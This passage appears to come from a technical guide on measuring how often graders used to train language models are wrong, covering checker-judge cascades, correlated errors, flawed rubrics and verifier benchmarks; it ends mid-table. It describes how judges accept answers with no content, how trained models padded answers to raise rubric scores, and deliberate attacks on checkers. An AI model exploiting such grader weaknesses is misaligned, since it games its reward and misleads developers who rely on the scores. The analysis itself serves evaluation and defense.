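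GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes on tasks with clear specifications, though a dozen cases are too few to rank the better judges. The researchers also checked only a sample of the programs that no judge or automated test had flagged, so the count leaves out most of what every detector missed.

Rating scales have a similar problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 10 of 90 responses had a human label of level 4 for complexity, but none of the five judges used level 4 or 5 in 450 ratings. A judge that never uses those levels could still match the human labels on up to 89% of the responses.

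To measure the judge's errors on rare cases, the developer needs more such cases than a random sample contains. Pan and colleagues made some by having a model edit a response just enough to break a criterion it had met, then having people confirm the change. On the drug task, the developer could add a dangerous recommendation to 100 otherwise good paragraphs and count how many the judge catches. This gives an error rate for that one fault, which the developer should keep separate from the average because edited errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

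### Answers with no content

A judge that does well on real answers can still accept text that doesn't answer the question. To test this, Huang and colleagues paired each of 471 mathematics problems and its reference answer with responses that contained no solution, and counted how often each judge called them correct. The last column below shows the average rate across the six types of response that the paper presents in most detail. Precision and recall are for real answers that a rule-based checker had rejected.

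| Judge | Type | Precision | Recall | Contentless answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | generative, general | 84% | 51% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | generative, general | 80% | 55% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | generative, general | 68% | 49% | 18% |
| The same model after training as a judge | generative, trained | 73% | 62% | 22% |
| General-Verifier | generative, trained | 90% | 86% | 14% |
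| xVerify-3B | discriminative, trained | 90% | 78% | 0.4% |

On real answers, General-Verifier has the same precision as xVerify-3B and better recall, but its false-positive rate on answers with no content is about 34 times as high. Training the small DeepSeek model as a judge improved its precision and recall but made it easier to fool on average.

A generative judge writes its reasoning before giving a verdict, while a discriminative one gives the verdict directly. Huang and colleagues suggest that superficial features of an answer can influence the written reasoning, and that training on a plain choice between correct and incorrect teaches a judge to ignore such features. That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the cause, since the judges also differ in their training data. Not all generative judges are easy to fool. Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.5% of the same six types.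 Size alone doesn't explain this, because the equally large mathematics version of that model accepted 16%.

Dropping the reasoning can also lower accuracy. In RubricEval, asking for reasons before the verdict raised balanced accuracy by 7 to 9 points. A discriminative judge is therefore sensible for comparing short answers with a reference, as in the first half of the drug task. For the paragraph, where the judge has to weigh evidence for each criterion, a generative judge may be worth the risk if it passes the contentless test first.

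This test needs no experts, because every acceptance is an error. It should include several types of response, since a judge can reject one type every time and accept another often. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, accepted between 0% and 17% of responses, depending on the type. These rates show which false positives a policy could exploit if it trained on the judge's scores. They don't measure how often a policy would produce such text, so they don't belong in the judge's ordinary FPR.

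## From the errors of the parts to the error of the whole grader

A developer who has measured the checker and the judge separately still doesn't know how often the whole grader is wrong. That error rate depends on how the grader combines the two verdicts and on how often both parts fail on the same output. It also depends on whether the criteria cover what experts care about, which can't be learned by testing either part.

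### Errors of a cascade

In a cascade, a wrong output gets through if the checker accepts it, or if the checker rejects it and the judge then accepts it. A correct output fails only if both parts reject it. Therefore

FPR = checker's FPR + (1 − checker's FPR) × judge's FPR on the checker's rejections,

FNR = checker's FNR × judge's FNR on the checker's rejections.

All of these figures come from the 10,000 estimates that the developer sorted into four cells. The checker rejected 4,821 wrong estimates, of which the judge accepted 405 (8.4%), and 679 correct ones, of which the judge rejected 184 (27%). The cascade's FPR is therefore 3.5% + 96.5% × 8.4% = 11.6%, and its FNR is 13.6% × 27% = 3.7%.

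Over all outputs, the judge's FNR is only 7.9%. Putting that figure into the formula would give the cascade an FNR of 1.1%, less than a third of the true value. Answers in a form the checker can't recognise are often harder for the judge to grade too, so the judge's FNR has to be measured on the outputs the checker rejects.

Huang and colleagues measured their judges both ways. The table gives average recall over four mathematics datasets. The checker, math-verify, had a recall of 93% on these datasets by itself.

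| Judge | Recall on all answers | Recall on the checker's rejections | Recall of the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 51% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 49% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92% | 59% | 96% |
| xVerify-3B | 95% | 78% | 98% |
| General-Verifier | 97% | 86% | 99% |

When tested on all answers, Qwen2.5-7B looks far better than the small DeepSeek model. In a cascade the two are almost equal, because most of the small model's extra mistakes are on easy answers that the checker has already accepted. The formula closely matches the measured results. On the DeepScaleR dataset, the checker missed 6.5% of the correct answers and General-Verifier missed 20% of those, so the cascade should miss 1.3% of the correct answers, which is what Huang and colleagues found.

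The extra recall comes with some false positives. On Skywork-OR1, where the checker's recall was lowest, adding the small DeepSeek model (the judge that Huang and colleagues first used in training) lowered precision from 98.8% to 95.4%. They don't give the solve rate, but random guessing had a precision of 18% on the checker's rejections, so about 18% of the rejected answers were correct, which implies a solve rate of roughly 64%. On this estimate, recall rose from 88% to 90% but the FPR rose from about 2% to 8%, so Youden's J fell from about 0.86 to 0.83. Adding a weak judge to a good checker can therefore make the grader worse. With General-Verifier as the judge, J rose to about 0.94.

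Repairing the checker also changes the judge's error rates. Suppose 300 of the 679 correct estimates that the checker rejected were rejected only because of a stray full stop, and the judge accepted all 300. Making the checker ignore the full stop cuts its FNR from 13.6% to 7.6%, but the judge's FNR on the remaining rejections rises from 27% to 49%. The cascade still rejects the same 184 correct estimates, so the repair saves 300 judge calls without making the grader more accurate.

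### Errors that both parts share

If the errors of the two parts were independent, a conjunction's FPR would be the product of their FPRs. In general,

FPR = checker's FPR × judge's FPR + covariance,

where the covariance, calculated over the wrong outputs, is positive if the parts tend to accept the same ones.

Both parts accepted 84 of the 4,995 wrong estimates, or 1.7%. If their errors were independent, the rate would have been 3.5% × 9.8% = 0.34%. The covariance of their errors therefore accounts for four fifths of the conjunction's FPR, even though the correlation on these outputs is only about 0.25.

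| Grader | FPR | FPR if errors were independent | FNR | FNR if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 3.5% | – | 13.6% | – |
| Judge alone | 9.8% | – | 7.9% | – |
| Cascade | 11.6% | 12.9% | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| Conjunction | 1.7% | 0.34% | 17.8% | 20.4% |

A developer chooses a cascade to avoid false negatives and a conjunction to avoid false positives. When the two parts make the same errors, the benefit is much smaller than the developer would expect from their separate error rates. The other error rate improves slightly, because parts that fail on the same outputs fail on fewer outputs in total.

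The 1.7% comes from 2 wrong outputs among 100 labelled ones, so the true figure could be from about 0.5% to 5.6%. Even the low end is more than twice the rate that independent errors would produce.

Correlated errors matter relatively more as the parts improve. Two parts that each have an FPR of 2% would together let through 0.04% of wrong outputs if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.1 raises that to 0.24%, six times as much.

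Errors can be much more strongly correlated between language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 human annotators on each of 1,000 items. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The paper converts this average into a number of effectively independent votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. For nine judges, that gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes.

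When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72% of items, compared with about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. The simulation already accounted for differences in item difficulty, which explained only 7% of the gap (14% with a finer grouping of items). Some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable readings, though, because a third of the items came from those the annotators disagreed on most.

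A checker and a judge probably share fewer errors than two language models do, unless both depend on the same input. If the statistician's 4.2 is wrong and both parts compare the agent's answer with it, they will make the same mistakes however different their methods are.

### Parts that check different things

On the full drug task, a conjunction should accept an output only if both the estimate and the paragraph are good. A bad output can have a bad estimate, a bad paragraph, or both, and the grader's FPR depends on how common each case is.

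Suppose the checker has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 2%, and the judge has a recall of 95% and an FPR of 20%. If only the paragraph is wrong, the grader accepts the output when the checker accepts the correct number and the judge accepts the faulty paragraph, which happens 0.90 × 0.20 = 18% of the time. The table compares 600 wrong outputs from an agent that often miscalculates with 600 from one that miscalculates less often. It assumes that the parts' errors are independent within each row.

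| What is wrong | Chance of acceptance | Often miscalculates: outputs | Falsely accepted | Calculates better: outputs | Falsely accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the interpretation | 18% | 150 | 27.0 | 450 | 81.0 |
| Only the number | 1.9% | 250 | 4.8 | 100 | 1.9 |
| Both | 0.4% | 200 | 0.8 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 600 | 32.6 (5.4%) | 600 | 83.1 (13.9%) |

The grader's FPR is two and a half times as high for the agent that calculates better, although neither part has changed. Training could easily produce this shift if the policy improves faster at calculating the number than at interpreting it.

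The table also shows which repairs would help. For the agent that calculates better, halving the judge's FPR would cut the grader's FPR from 13.9% to 7.1%, while halving the checker's would cut it only to 13.7%. Raising the checker's recall to 100% would increase the grader's FPR to 15.4%, because some of the outputs in which the checker wrongly rejects a correct number also have a bad paragraph.

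A single FPR for the whole grader soon goes out of date, because the mix of wrong outputs changes. It is better to report the acceptance rate for each kind of wrong output, along with the number of each kind. Anyone can then recalculate the overall FPR for a new mix, as long as the parts' error rates stay the same.

### Criteria that miss what experts want

Experts can also reject an output that both parts grade correctly. Suppose the agent that often miscalculates also produced 400 outputs with a correct estimate and a paragraph that meets every criterion, but experts reject 40 of them because the main finding is buried under a page of irrelevant caveats, a flaw that no criterion covers. The grader accepts 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of these 40, or about 34, the same rate as for other good outputs. Its FPR against the experts' overall verdict is then 67 out of 640, or 10.4%, instead of 5.4%. A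 perfect checker and a perfect judge would accept all 40, so improving the parts can't bring the FPR below 6.3%.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this kind of error by having the same three-model panel compare pairs of responses, both with and without access to the rubrics. One response in each pair came from a model trained on medical rubrics with the stronger of their two training judges, and the other came from the same model before that training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

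The trained model's responses, which had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, were more complete but scored lower on factual correctness, relevance and especially conciseness. The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to content that a response should include and less than 9% to errors or content to avoid. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to things to avoid. On 33% of the HealthBench prompts where both the rubrics and the general comparison had a clear winner, the rubrics favoured the trained model and the general comparison favoured the untrained one. With the original rubrics, the figure was 70%.

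The prompt for the general comparison told the judges to penalise padding and to prefer a short accurate response over a long one with errors, so some of their preference for the untrained model came from the prompt. The result shows that the rubrics and a plausible general standard disagree. It does not show which is closer to what experts want, because no physician compared these responses.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of the problem to the weighted sum that turns separate verdicts into a score. In such a sum, unneeded advice can make up for a missed emergency referral. After a small model was trained on medical rubrics, its score on criteria written for each case rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on general physician-written criteria held out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model did the scoring in both cases. The researchers then grouped the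 same criteria, without rewording them, so that a group counted only if the response met every criterion in it. Training on these groups recovered about a third of the loss, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none.

So a set of sensible criteria can still make a bad grader if the rule that combines them is wrong. But the rule is only part of the problem. The researchers' best version also voids a group if the response does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care, and it still reached only 36.8, far below the untrained model. Missing criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues blame, may explain some of the remaining gap.

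The study also shows why a language model without a rubric is a poor substitute for experts here. In medicine, two such judges rated the untrained model higher. In science, one rated it higher in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%.

Another test from the same paper needs no training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, although a harmless paraphrase also changed the score by about 1 point. On the drug task, a developer could delete the warning about age or add a page of caveats. If an expert agrees that the edit makes the paragraph worse but the score doesn't fall, either the judge missed the change or the criteria don't cover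 it.

Software tests have the same limitation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that maintainers of open-source projects would have turned down roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

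Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so the researchers mixed in human-written patches that were known to be good, as LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests* describes. The acceptance rate for those patches provides a baseline. For example, if maintainers accepted 80% of the good human patches and 40% of the agents' passing ones, the adjusted share would be 40/80, or half. METR's figure of roughly half already includes this kind of adjustment.

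daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, a summary of the study, lists code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures of core functionality among the reasons for rejection. A patch that doesn't fix the issue is a false positive of the tests. A patch that fixes it with code nobody wants to maintain is a fault in the criteria, because the tests were never meant to measure quality. This distinction probably explains much of the difference from Rajan's audit, in which a model reviewer judged only 1% to 7% of passing patches to be wrong fixes, although the agents and tasks also differed.

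METR adds that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their patches after feedback, so the result doesn't show a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may write code that maintainers like better.

### Finding the cause of each error

To find out why a grader disagrees with experts, a developer needs two sets of labels. The experts first say whether the whole output is acceptable, before they see the rubric, so that it can't influence them. They then say whether the estimate is right and whether the paragraph meets each criterion.

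For every output where the grader's verdict differs from the overall label, the developer replaces both parts' verdicts with the experts' labels for those parts and combines them using the grader's rule. If the result still differs from the overall label, the fault lies in the criteria or the rule. If it now matches, the error comes from whichever part had a wrong verdict, or is shared if both did. The table applies this to a conjunction on the drug task.

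| Overall expert label | Estimate: expert's label and checker's verdict | Paragraph: expert's label and judge's verdict | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | right, accepted | fails, accepted | Judge |
| Wrong | wrong, accepted | passes, accepted | Checker |
| Wrong | wrong, accepted | fails, accepted | Shared |
| Wrong | right, accepted | passes, accepted | Criteria |
| Correct | right, rejected | passes, accepted | Checker |
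| Correct | right, rejected | passes, rejected | Shared |
| Correct | right, accepted | fails, rejected | Criteria |

In the last row, the rubric requires something that the experts don't consider necessary. For a cascade, the developer also has to run the judge on the outputs that the checker wrongly accepted to find out whether the judge would have made the same mistake.

For the agent that often miscalculates, this procedure would trace about 34 of the 67 false acceptances to the criteria, 27 to the judge, 5 to the checker and 1 to the judge and checker together. Halving the judge's FPR would remove about 14 of them. Adding a criterion against burying the main finding would remove about 27, even if the judge missed this fault as often as it misses others.

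Overly strict tests can be hard to classify. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests from open-source projects can be too strict because developers wrote them to validate one specific change. Such a test does what its author intended but can reject a valid patch. It makes sense to count that rejection as a checker error because the remedy is to change the test.

### Validating only the judge

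Ma and colleagues built a hybrid grader to train an agent that answers technical questions from cloud-computing customers. They checked the grader's judge against experts and found a kappa of 0.82, but we can infer little from that about the rest of the grader.

A program first compares the agent's action with the one in the service log. If the agent replies where the log has a tool call, or the reverse, the agent scores zero. The program grades tool calls by exact match. For written replies, a small language model called a reranker scores how consistent the reply is with the logged one. A score between 0.6 and 0.9 becomes the reward. Below 0.6, the reranker's score counts for 5% of the reward and the judge's for 95%. Above 0.9, the weights are 72% and 28%.

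The experts labelled 91 of the 152 cases positive and 61 negative. Ma and colleagues don't say how many of the judge's 13 mistakes were false positives and how many were false negatives. The kappa rules out only three or fewer false positives, which would have made it round to 0.83. The judge's FPR could therefore be anywhere from 7% (4 of 61) to 21% (13 of 61), and its FNR from 0% to 10%.

The 152 labels also don't show how often the program gives zero to a sensible clarifying question because the log happened to contain a tool call. They don't test the reranker either, which alone decides the reward for every reply it scores between 0.6 and 0.9. Ma and colleagues chose the thresholds and weights without expert labels, to match the ranking that four other language models gave the replies. The combined score had a rank correlation of 0.517 with that ranking, about the same as the judge alone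 and well above the reranker's 0.330. The reranker, the judge and two of the four models belong to the Qwen family, so a shared bias could have raised these figures.

An example from Ma and colleagues shows why the parts' errors don't simply add up. A customer asked about a database event without giving an instance ID, so the right reply was to ask for it. The reranker scored one premature answer highest, and the judge scored another highest. These errors partly cancelled in the combined score, which put the correct reply first at 0.88, though the two premature answers still got 0.80 and 0.76. Ma and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often errors cancel.

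The closest they come to an expert judgment of the whole system is a blinded review of 1,000 real tickets. Engineers would have used 46.0% of the replies from the agent trained with the hybrid grader, compared with 44.5% after training with the judge alone and 44.8% with the reranker alone. The review compares trained agents, so it doesn't measure the grader's error rates. To measure those, experts would have to label a sample of replies and tool calls that covers every route through the grader.

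### Sending only uncertain cases to the judge

Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, measured a hybrid as a whole. In their system, PAJAMA, a language model wrote 80 short programs that score a response on features such as whether it stays on topic. The programs that did best on a small labelled set vote on which of two responses is better, and a language-model judge decides when the vote is uncertain. Unlike the judge in an ordinary cascade, this one can overturn either verdict. The accuracy of the whole is

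share kept × programs' accuracy on those pairs + share sent on × judge's accuracy on those pairs.

Suppose the programs are confident about 65% of pairs, and are right on 88% of those but only 60% of the rest. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of the confident pairs and 70% of the uncertain ones. The programs alone score 78% and the judge alone 77%, but using the judge only for the uncertain pairs scores 82%. Sending more pairs to the judge would lower the score, because the programs are better than the judge on the pairs they are confident about.

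The measured results follow this pattern. On average over five datasets, the programs alone were right on 78.1% of pairs. Sending uncertain pairs to OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, was 5.0 points more accurate than using that model alone, and 2.9 times as fast. For most of the small judges, accuracy peaked when the programs sent on 32% to 42% of the pairs.

At least two of the five datasets, Prometheus and JudgeLM, have labels from GPT-4, so part of this accuracy is agreement with another language model. Choosing the better of two responses also doesn't show whether either one is good enough to accept, so the results can't be converted into an FPR or an FNR.

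Programs that a language model writes can also share its biases. When the researchers added rich formatting to one of two equally good responses, the programs changed their verdict 23% of the time, more often than any of the nine language-model judges in the same test. Some of the programs gave bonus points for bullets and numbered lists. If the programs are confident in such a verdict, the router doesn't send the pair to the judge. An ideal router that sent the judge exactly the pairs the programs got wrong did better than routing by either measure of uncertainty, so the programs were confident in some of their mistakes.

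## Verifier benchmarks released since 2025

A developer who has no expert labels yet can start by looking up how a checker or a judge performed on a public verifier benchmark. Each item in such a benchmark consists of a question, a reference answer, a model's output and a human verdict on whether the output is correct. For the estimate in the drug task, these would be the instructions and patient records, the statistician's 4.2, the agent's answer and an expert's "correct" or "wrong". The grader is given everything except the human verdict, and its accuracy is the share of items on which its verdict matches the human one.

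Older benchmarks for reward models (language models trained to score outputs), such as RewardBench, instead test whether the model can pick the better of two outputs. A grader can rank outputs well and still be bad at deciding which to accept. If it gives a correct answer 0.9 and a wrong one 0.8, it has ranked them correctly, but both will pass if the pass mark is below 0.8.

A judge's accuracy also depends heavily on seeing the reference answer. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) hid the reference from the judge Qwen3-32B, and its accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9% because it then had to solve each problem itself. A grader that scores high on these benchmarks can therefore compare answers with a reference, but it may do much worse on tasks that have none.

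### Five benchmarks of answer matching

Two of the benchmarks below are called VerifyBench, and two papers use the name VerifierBench, so published scores are easy to mix up.

To build their VerifyBench, Yan and colleagues had 22 models answer 8,000 questions from 41 datasets. Llama-3.3-70B labelled each answer correct or wrong, and the researchers picked two answers of each kind per question. At least two people then checked each label, and a doctoral student settled disagreements. The annotators were students and a recent graduate who had worked on model reasoning for five months to a year. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer.

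VerifyBench-Hard, from the same paper, started with 1.45 million answers from 18 models. Five strong judges graded them, and the researchers sampled from the answers on which the judges split three to two. After human labelling, 1,000 answers remained.

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a separate benchmark built from university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The model QwQ-32B wrote all the answers, which average about 4,500 tokens. Two annotators labelled each answer and a third person reviewed the labels.

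*SCI-Verifier* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SCI-VerifyBench, which has 500 items in each of five fields. In each field, 350 items are real answers and 150 are reference answers that the researchers rewrote in an equivalent form, for example by rearranging a formula. They kept items on which five models disagreed but the human experts all agreed.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew VerifierBench, the benchmark in *CompassVerifier*, from 1.3 million answers by 53 models. It has a third label, "invalid", for truncated or repetitive outputs, refusals and faulty questions. For most of their results, they count answers with this label as wrong.

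| Benchmark | Items | Correct answers | Score for rejecting everything | Highest score in these papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench | 2,000 | 50% | 50% | 95.9% (gpt-oss-120b) |
| VerifyBench-Hard | 1,000 | 29% | 70.9% | 90.4% (GPT-5) |
| Li and colleagues' VerifyBench | 3,989 | 45% | 55% | 91.1% (Qwen3-14B) |
| SCI-VerifyBench | 2,500 | about 50% | about 50% | 86.3% (SCI-Verifier-8B) |
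| Liu and colleagues' VerifierBench | 2,817 | 39% | 61% | 93.0% (SCI-Verifier-8B) |

All these scores date from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. Zheng and colleagues trained SCI-Verifier-8B on data from the same process that produced SCI-VerifyBench, which gives it an advantage over GPT-5 (84.9%) on that benchmark. The two models were level on VerifyBench-Hard.

### Why accuracy is not enough

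On VerifyBench-Hard, 709 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, so a grader that rejects everything scores 70.9%. The rule-based checker math-verify scored 76.0%, only 51 more correct verdicts than that. The best judge that Yan and colleagues tested, gpt-oss-120b, scored 87.9%, but 12 of their 21 general-purpose judges scored below 70.9%. (The paper's text gives 72.4% as the highest score, which seems to be left over from an earlier version.)

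Accuracy determines only the total number of mistakes, which equals 291 × FNR + 709 × FPR, so many pairs of error rates give the same accuracy. The table shows the two extremes for each grader.

| Grader | Mistakes | If as many as possible are false negatives | If all are false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 240 | FNR 82%, FPR 0%, J = 0.18 | FNR 0%, FPR 34%, J = 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 274 | FNR 94%, FPR 0%, J = 0.06 | FNR 0%, FPR 39%, J = 0.61 |
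| gpt-oss-120b | 121 | FNR 42%, FPR 0%, J = 0.58 | FNR 0%, FPR 17%, J = 0.83 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 453 | FNR 100%, FPR 23%, J = −0.23 | FNR 0%, FPR 64%, J = 0.36 |

Math-verify is probably near the left-hand extreme, because Huang and colleagues found that it rarely accepts wrong answers in mathematics. If so, it rejected about four fifths of the correct answers, partly because it was not designed for multiple-choice or text answers, which make up two thirds of the items. GPT-4o may be nearer the right-hand extreme, since Yan and colleagues observed that larger models tend to accept wrong answers. It would then have a much higher J than math-verify despite its lower accuracy. If both were at these extremes and graded outputs from a policy that solves 80% of problems, math-verify would be right 34% of the time and GPT-4o 92%.

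A judge that scores below 70.9% can also still be useful, since Llama-3.3-70B could have a J as high as 0.36.

A second published figure is often enough to separate the two rates. Liu and colleagues report F1 as well as accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard. Rearranging the F1 formula gives the number of correct answers that a grader with E mistakes accepted:

TP = E × F1 / (2 × (1 − F1)).

DeepSeek-V3 had an accuracy of 81.8% and an F1 of 0.622. It therefore rejected about 141 of the 291 correct answers, an FNR of 49%, and accepted about 41 wrong ones, an FPR of 6%. By the same calculation, xVerify-8B, a judge trained to match answers, had an FNR of 30% and an FPR of 11%. Their accuracies differ by only 1.4 points, but DeepSeek-V3 rejected far more correct answers and xVerify-8B accepted about twice as many wrong ones. These estimates assume that F1 refers to the "correct" verdict and that the benchmark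 had the same 291 correct answers when the judges were tested.

Li and colleagues report both accuracy and recall, which can rank judges in opposite orders. In mathematics, when the judges saw the full response but had to answer briefly, xVerify-8B had an accuracy of 82% and a recall of 56%, while Qwen2.5-7B had an accuracy of 78% and a recall of 92%. Converting these figures to false positive rates would be risky. Nearly all of the paper's biology accuracies are multiples of 1/249, which suggests they come from 249 answers rather than the roughly 1,000 the paper describes. The recall figures for the smallest and largest xVerify models are also swapped between two tables, so one table probably has its rows mixed up.

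### How the choice of items affects the scores

Choosing items because judges disagree on them lowers those judges' scores. Every answer that qualified for VerifyBench-Hard had split the five screening judges three to two, so either two or three of them were right each time. Their average accuracy must therefore be between 40% and 60%, however good they are. The published average is 60.6%, slightly over the limit, presumably because some verdicts changed when the researchers ran the judges again. On the ordinary VerifyBench, the same five judges scored between 83% and 96%. Four of them are among the 12 that did worse than rejecting everything, but a developer can learn little from that about how those four would do in normal use. The limit doesn't apply to other models, so gpt-oss-120b has an advantage over the screening judges.

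Selecting only answers on which the judges disagreed also excluded the mistakes they all shared, such as wrong answers that all five accepted. Liu and colleagues similarly discarded answers on which three Qwen2.5 models agreed, because they considered those answers trivial. The models were probably all wrong about some of them, and a developer who trains against a judge needs to know about these shared mistakes more than about the disputed cases.

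Accuracy is easier to interpret when a benchmark has equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, as Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench does. J is then twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 95.9% means a J of 0.92. But a grader's precision will be higher on this benchmark than on a weak policy's outputs, where a smaller share of answers is correct.

Llama-3.3-70B's first round of labels influenced VerifyBench too. A question qualified only if the model labeled at least two answers correct and at least two wrong, which excludes many questions that nearly all models solve or nearly all fail. The annotators could also see Llama's labels as they worked, whereas the review for VerifyBench-Hard was blind.

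Huang and colleagues found that checkers tend to miss more correct answers from stronger models, so the age of the outputs matters. All five benchmarks use answers from models released in 2025 or earlier, and Li and colleagues' answers come from a single model. One way to make old outputs harder to grade is to rewrite them, as SCI-VerifyBench does. GPT-5 scored below 50% on the rewritten answers in mathematics and physics. If nearly all the rewrites are correct, as Zheng and colleagues intended, its FNR on the rewrites in those subjects was above 50%. Real answers probably take such forms less often.

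The prompt can change a score more than the choice of judge does, even on the same items. Qwen2.5-72B scored 62.4% on VerifyBench-Hard when tested by Yan et al., 78.5% by Liu et al. and 85.2% by Zheng et al. Yan et al. told judges to ignore units, symbols and approximation, which may have encouraged false positives. When Zheng et al. compared two prompts, one Qwen3 model scored 88.7% with one and 75.4% with the other. Developers should therefore rerun a benchmark with the prompt their training code will use.

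### Agents and scientific tasks

Benchmarks from 2026 extend the format to agents, where the grader has to judge a long series of actions. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) released CUAVerifierBench with their paper *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. It contains 246 attempts at web tasks by the agent Fara-7B. People labelled whether each attempt achieved the user's goal and, separately, whether the agent acted sensibly, because an agent can act sensibly and still fail when a product is out of stock.

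The table shows results for the goal labels on the 140 attempts that Microsoft's own annotators judged. WebVoyager and WebJudge are existing judges, and the researchers built the Universal Verifier.

| Judge | Model | Accuracy | FPR | FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 67% | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 70% | 10% | 44% | 0.46 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 72% | 22% | 33% | 0.45 |
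| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 64% | 7% | 57% | 0.36 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 1% | 32% | 0.67 |

Switching the WebVoyager judge to a stronger model raised its accuracy by only 3 points but made it strict instead of lenient. The same switch made WebJudge worse overall. Accuracy alone would not show most of these changes.

Rosset and colleagues tested successive versions of the Universal Verifier on these 140 attempts while developing it, so the other 106, which outside annotators labelled, are a fairer test. Its FPR on those 106 was 8% and its FNR 31%, for a J of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for WebVoyager with GPT-5.2. When the outside annotators then read the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed real failures they had missed or deferred to the verifier.

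The same team re-examined 30 web-agent runs that AgentRewardBench counts as successes and rejected 8 of them. AgentRewardBench is a 2025 benchmark of 1,302 runs with expert labels. The team calls the result a false positive rate of about 0.27, but that rate would be a share of the runs that actually failed. Because 8 out of 30 is a share of accepted runs, it implies that the human labels have a precision of about 73%.

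*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a model can write a good checker. An agent receives a task and writes a program that should accept every valid solution and reject the rest. The researchers run the program on hidden solutions, 4,993 across 222 tasks, of which 31% are valid and 16% are deliberate attacks on the checker. The score is J averaged over tasks and multiplied by 100, so a checker that rejects everything scores zero.

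OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.1, when the models used a common set of agent tools. Its checkers accepted 67% of valid solutions and rejected 95% of invalid ones. All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. In the records Yin and colleagues analysed, at least 88% of the false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. In GRPO training, the policy would learn nothing from such a task. Resistance to attacks can be equally misleading. On tasks that involve changing an environment's state, GPT-5.6 Sol's checkers accepted no attacks, but they also accepted only 23% of valid solutions.

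The researchers labelled these solutions according to how they had constructed each one, with no expert labelling, and compared the labels with the results of the original benchmark's checker. The comparison exposed faults, including a program in Terminal-Bench that counted skipped tests as passes, and led the researchers to drop 45 of 267 tasks. It would miss any mistake that the constructed label and the original checker share.

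For scientific work, *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports a blinded audit of one verifier. Two annotators judged 200 cases, two from each sampled task, with one expected to be valid and the other invalid. Compared with their final labels, the verifier wrongly accepted two cases and wrongly rejected two, a rate of 2% for each type of error. The mistakes involved numerical tolerances and equivalent geometries. With about 100 cases of each kind, either true rate could be as high as 7%. The invalid cases were also deliberate alterations, which may be easier to catch than an agent's own mistakes.

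### Do the scores predict training results?

Yan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on mathematics with four different judges. The two that scored 92.0% and 94.8% on VerifyBench produced clear gains. The other two scored 61.0% and 81.1%, and Yan and colleagues report that weaker judges "may even degrade" the model. Gupta and Joshi summarise the result as harm at or below 81% and improvement at or above 92%. This is some evidence that very poor scores are a warning, but the experiment can't establish a threshold because it trained only one model and used only four judges, none of which scored between 81.1% and 92.0%.

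The judge that scored 81.1% had a J of 0.62 on the benchmark, so it was much more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. If it still harmed the policy, its errors were probably more frequent on the policy's outputs than on the benchmark, or easier to repeat. VerifyBench-Hard would have been a worse guide to training results. The judge that scored 92.0% on VerifyBench scored 72.4% on the hard version, below math-verify, but it trained the policy well.

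Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with another small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The last column shows its score on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems.

| Grader used in training | Accuracy on VerifierBench | MATH500 after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 34.1% |
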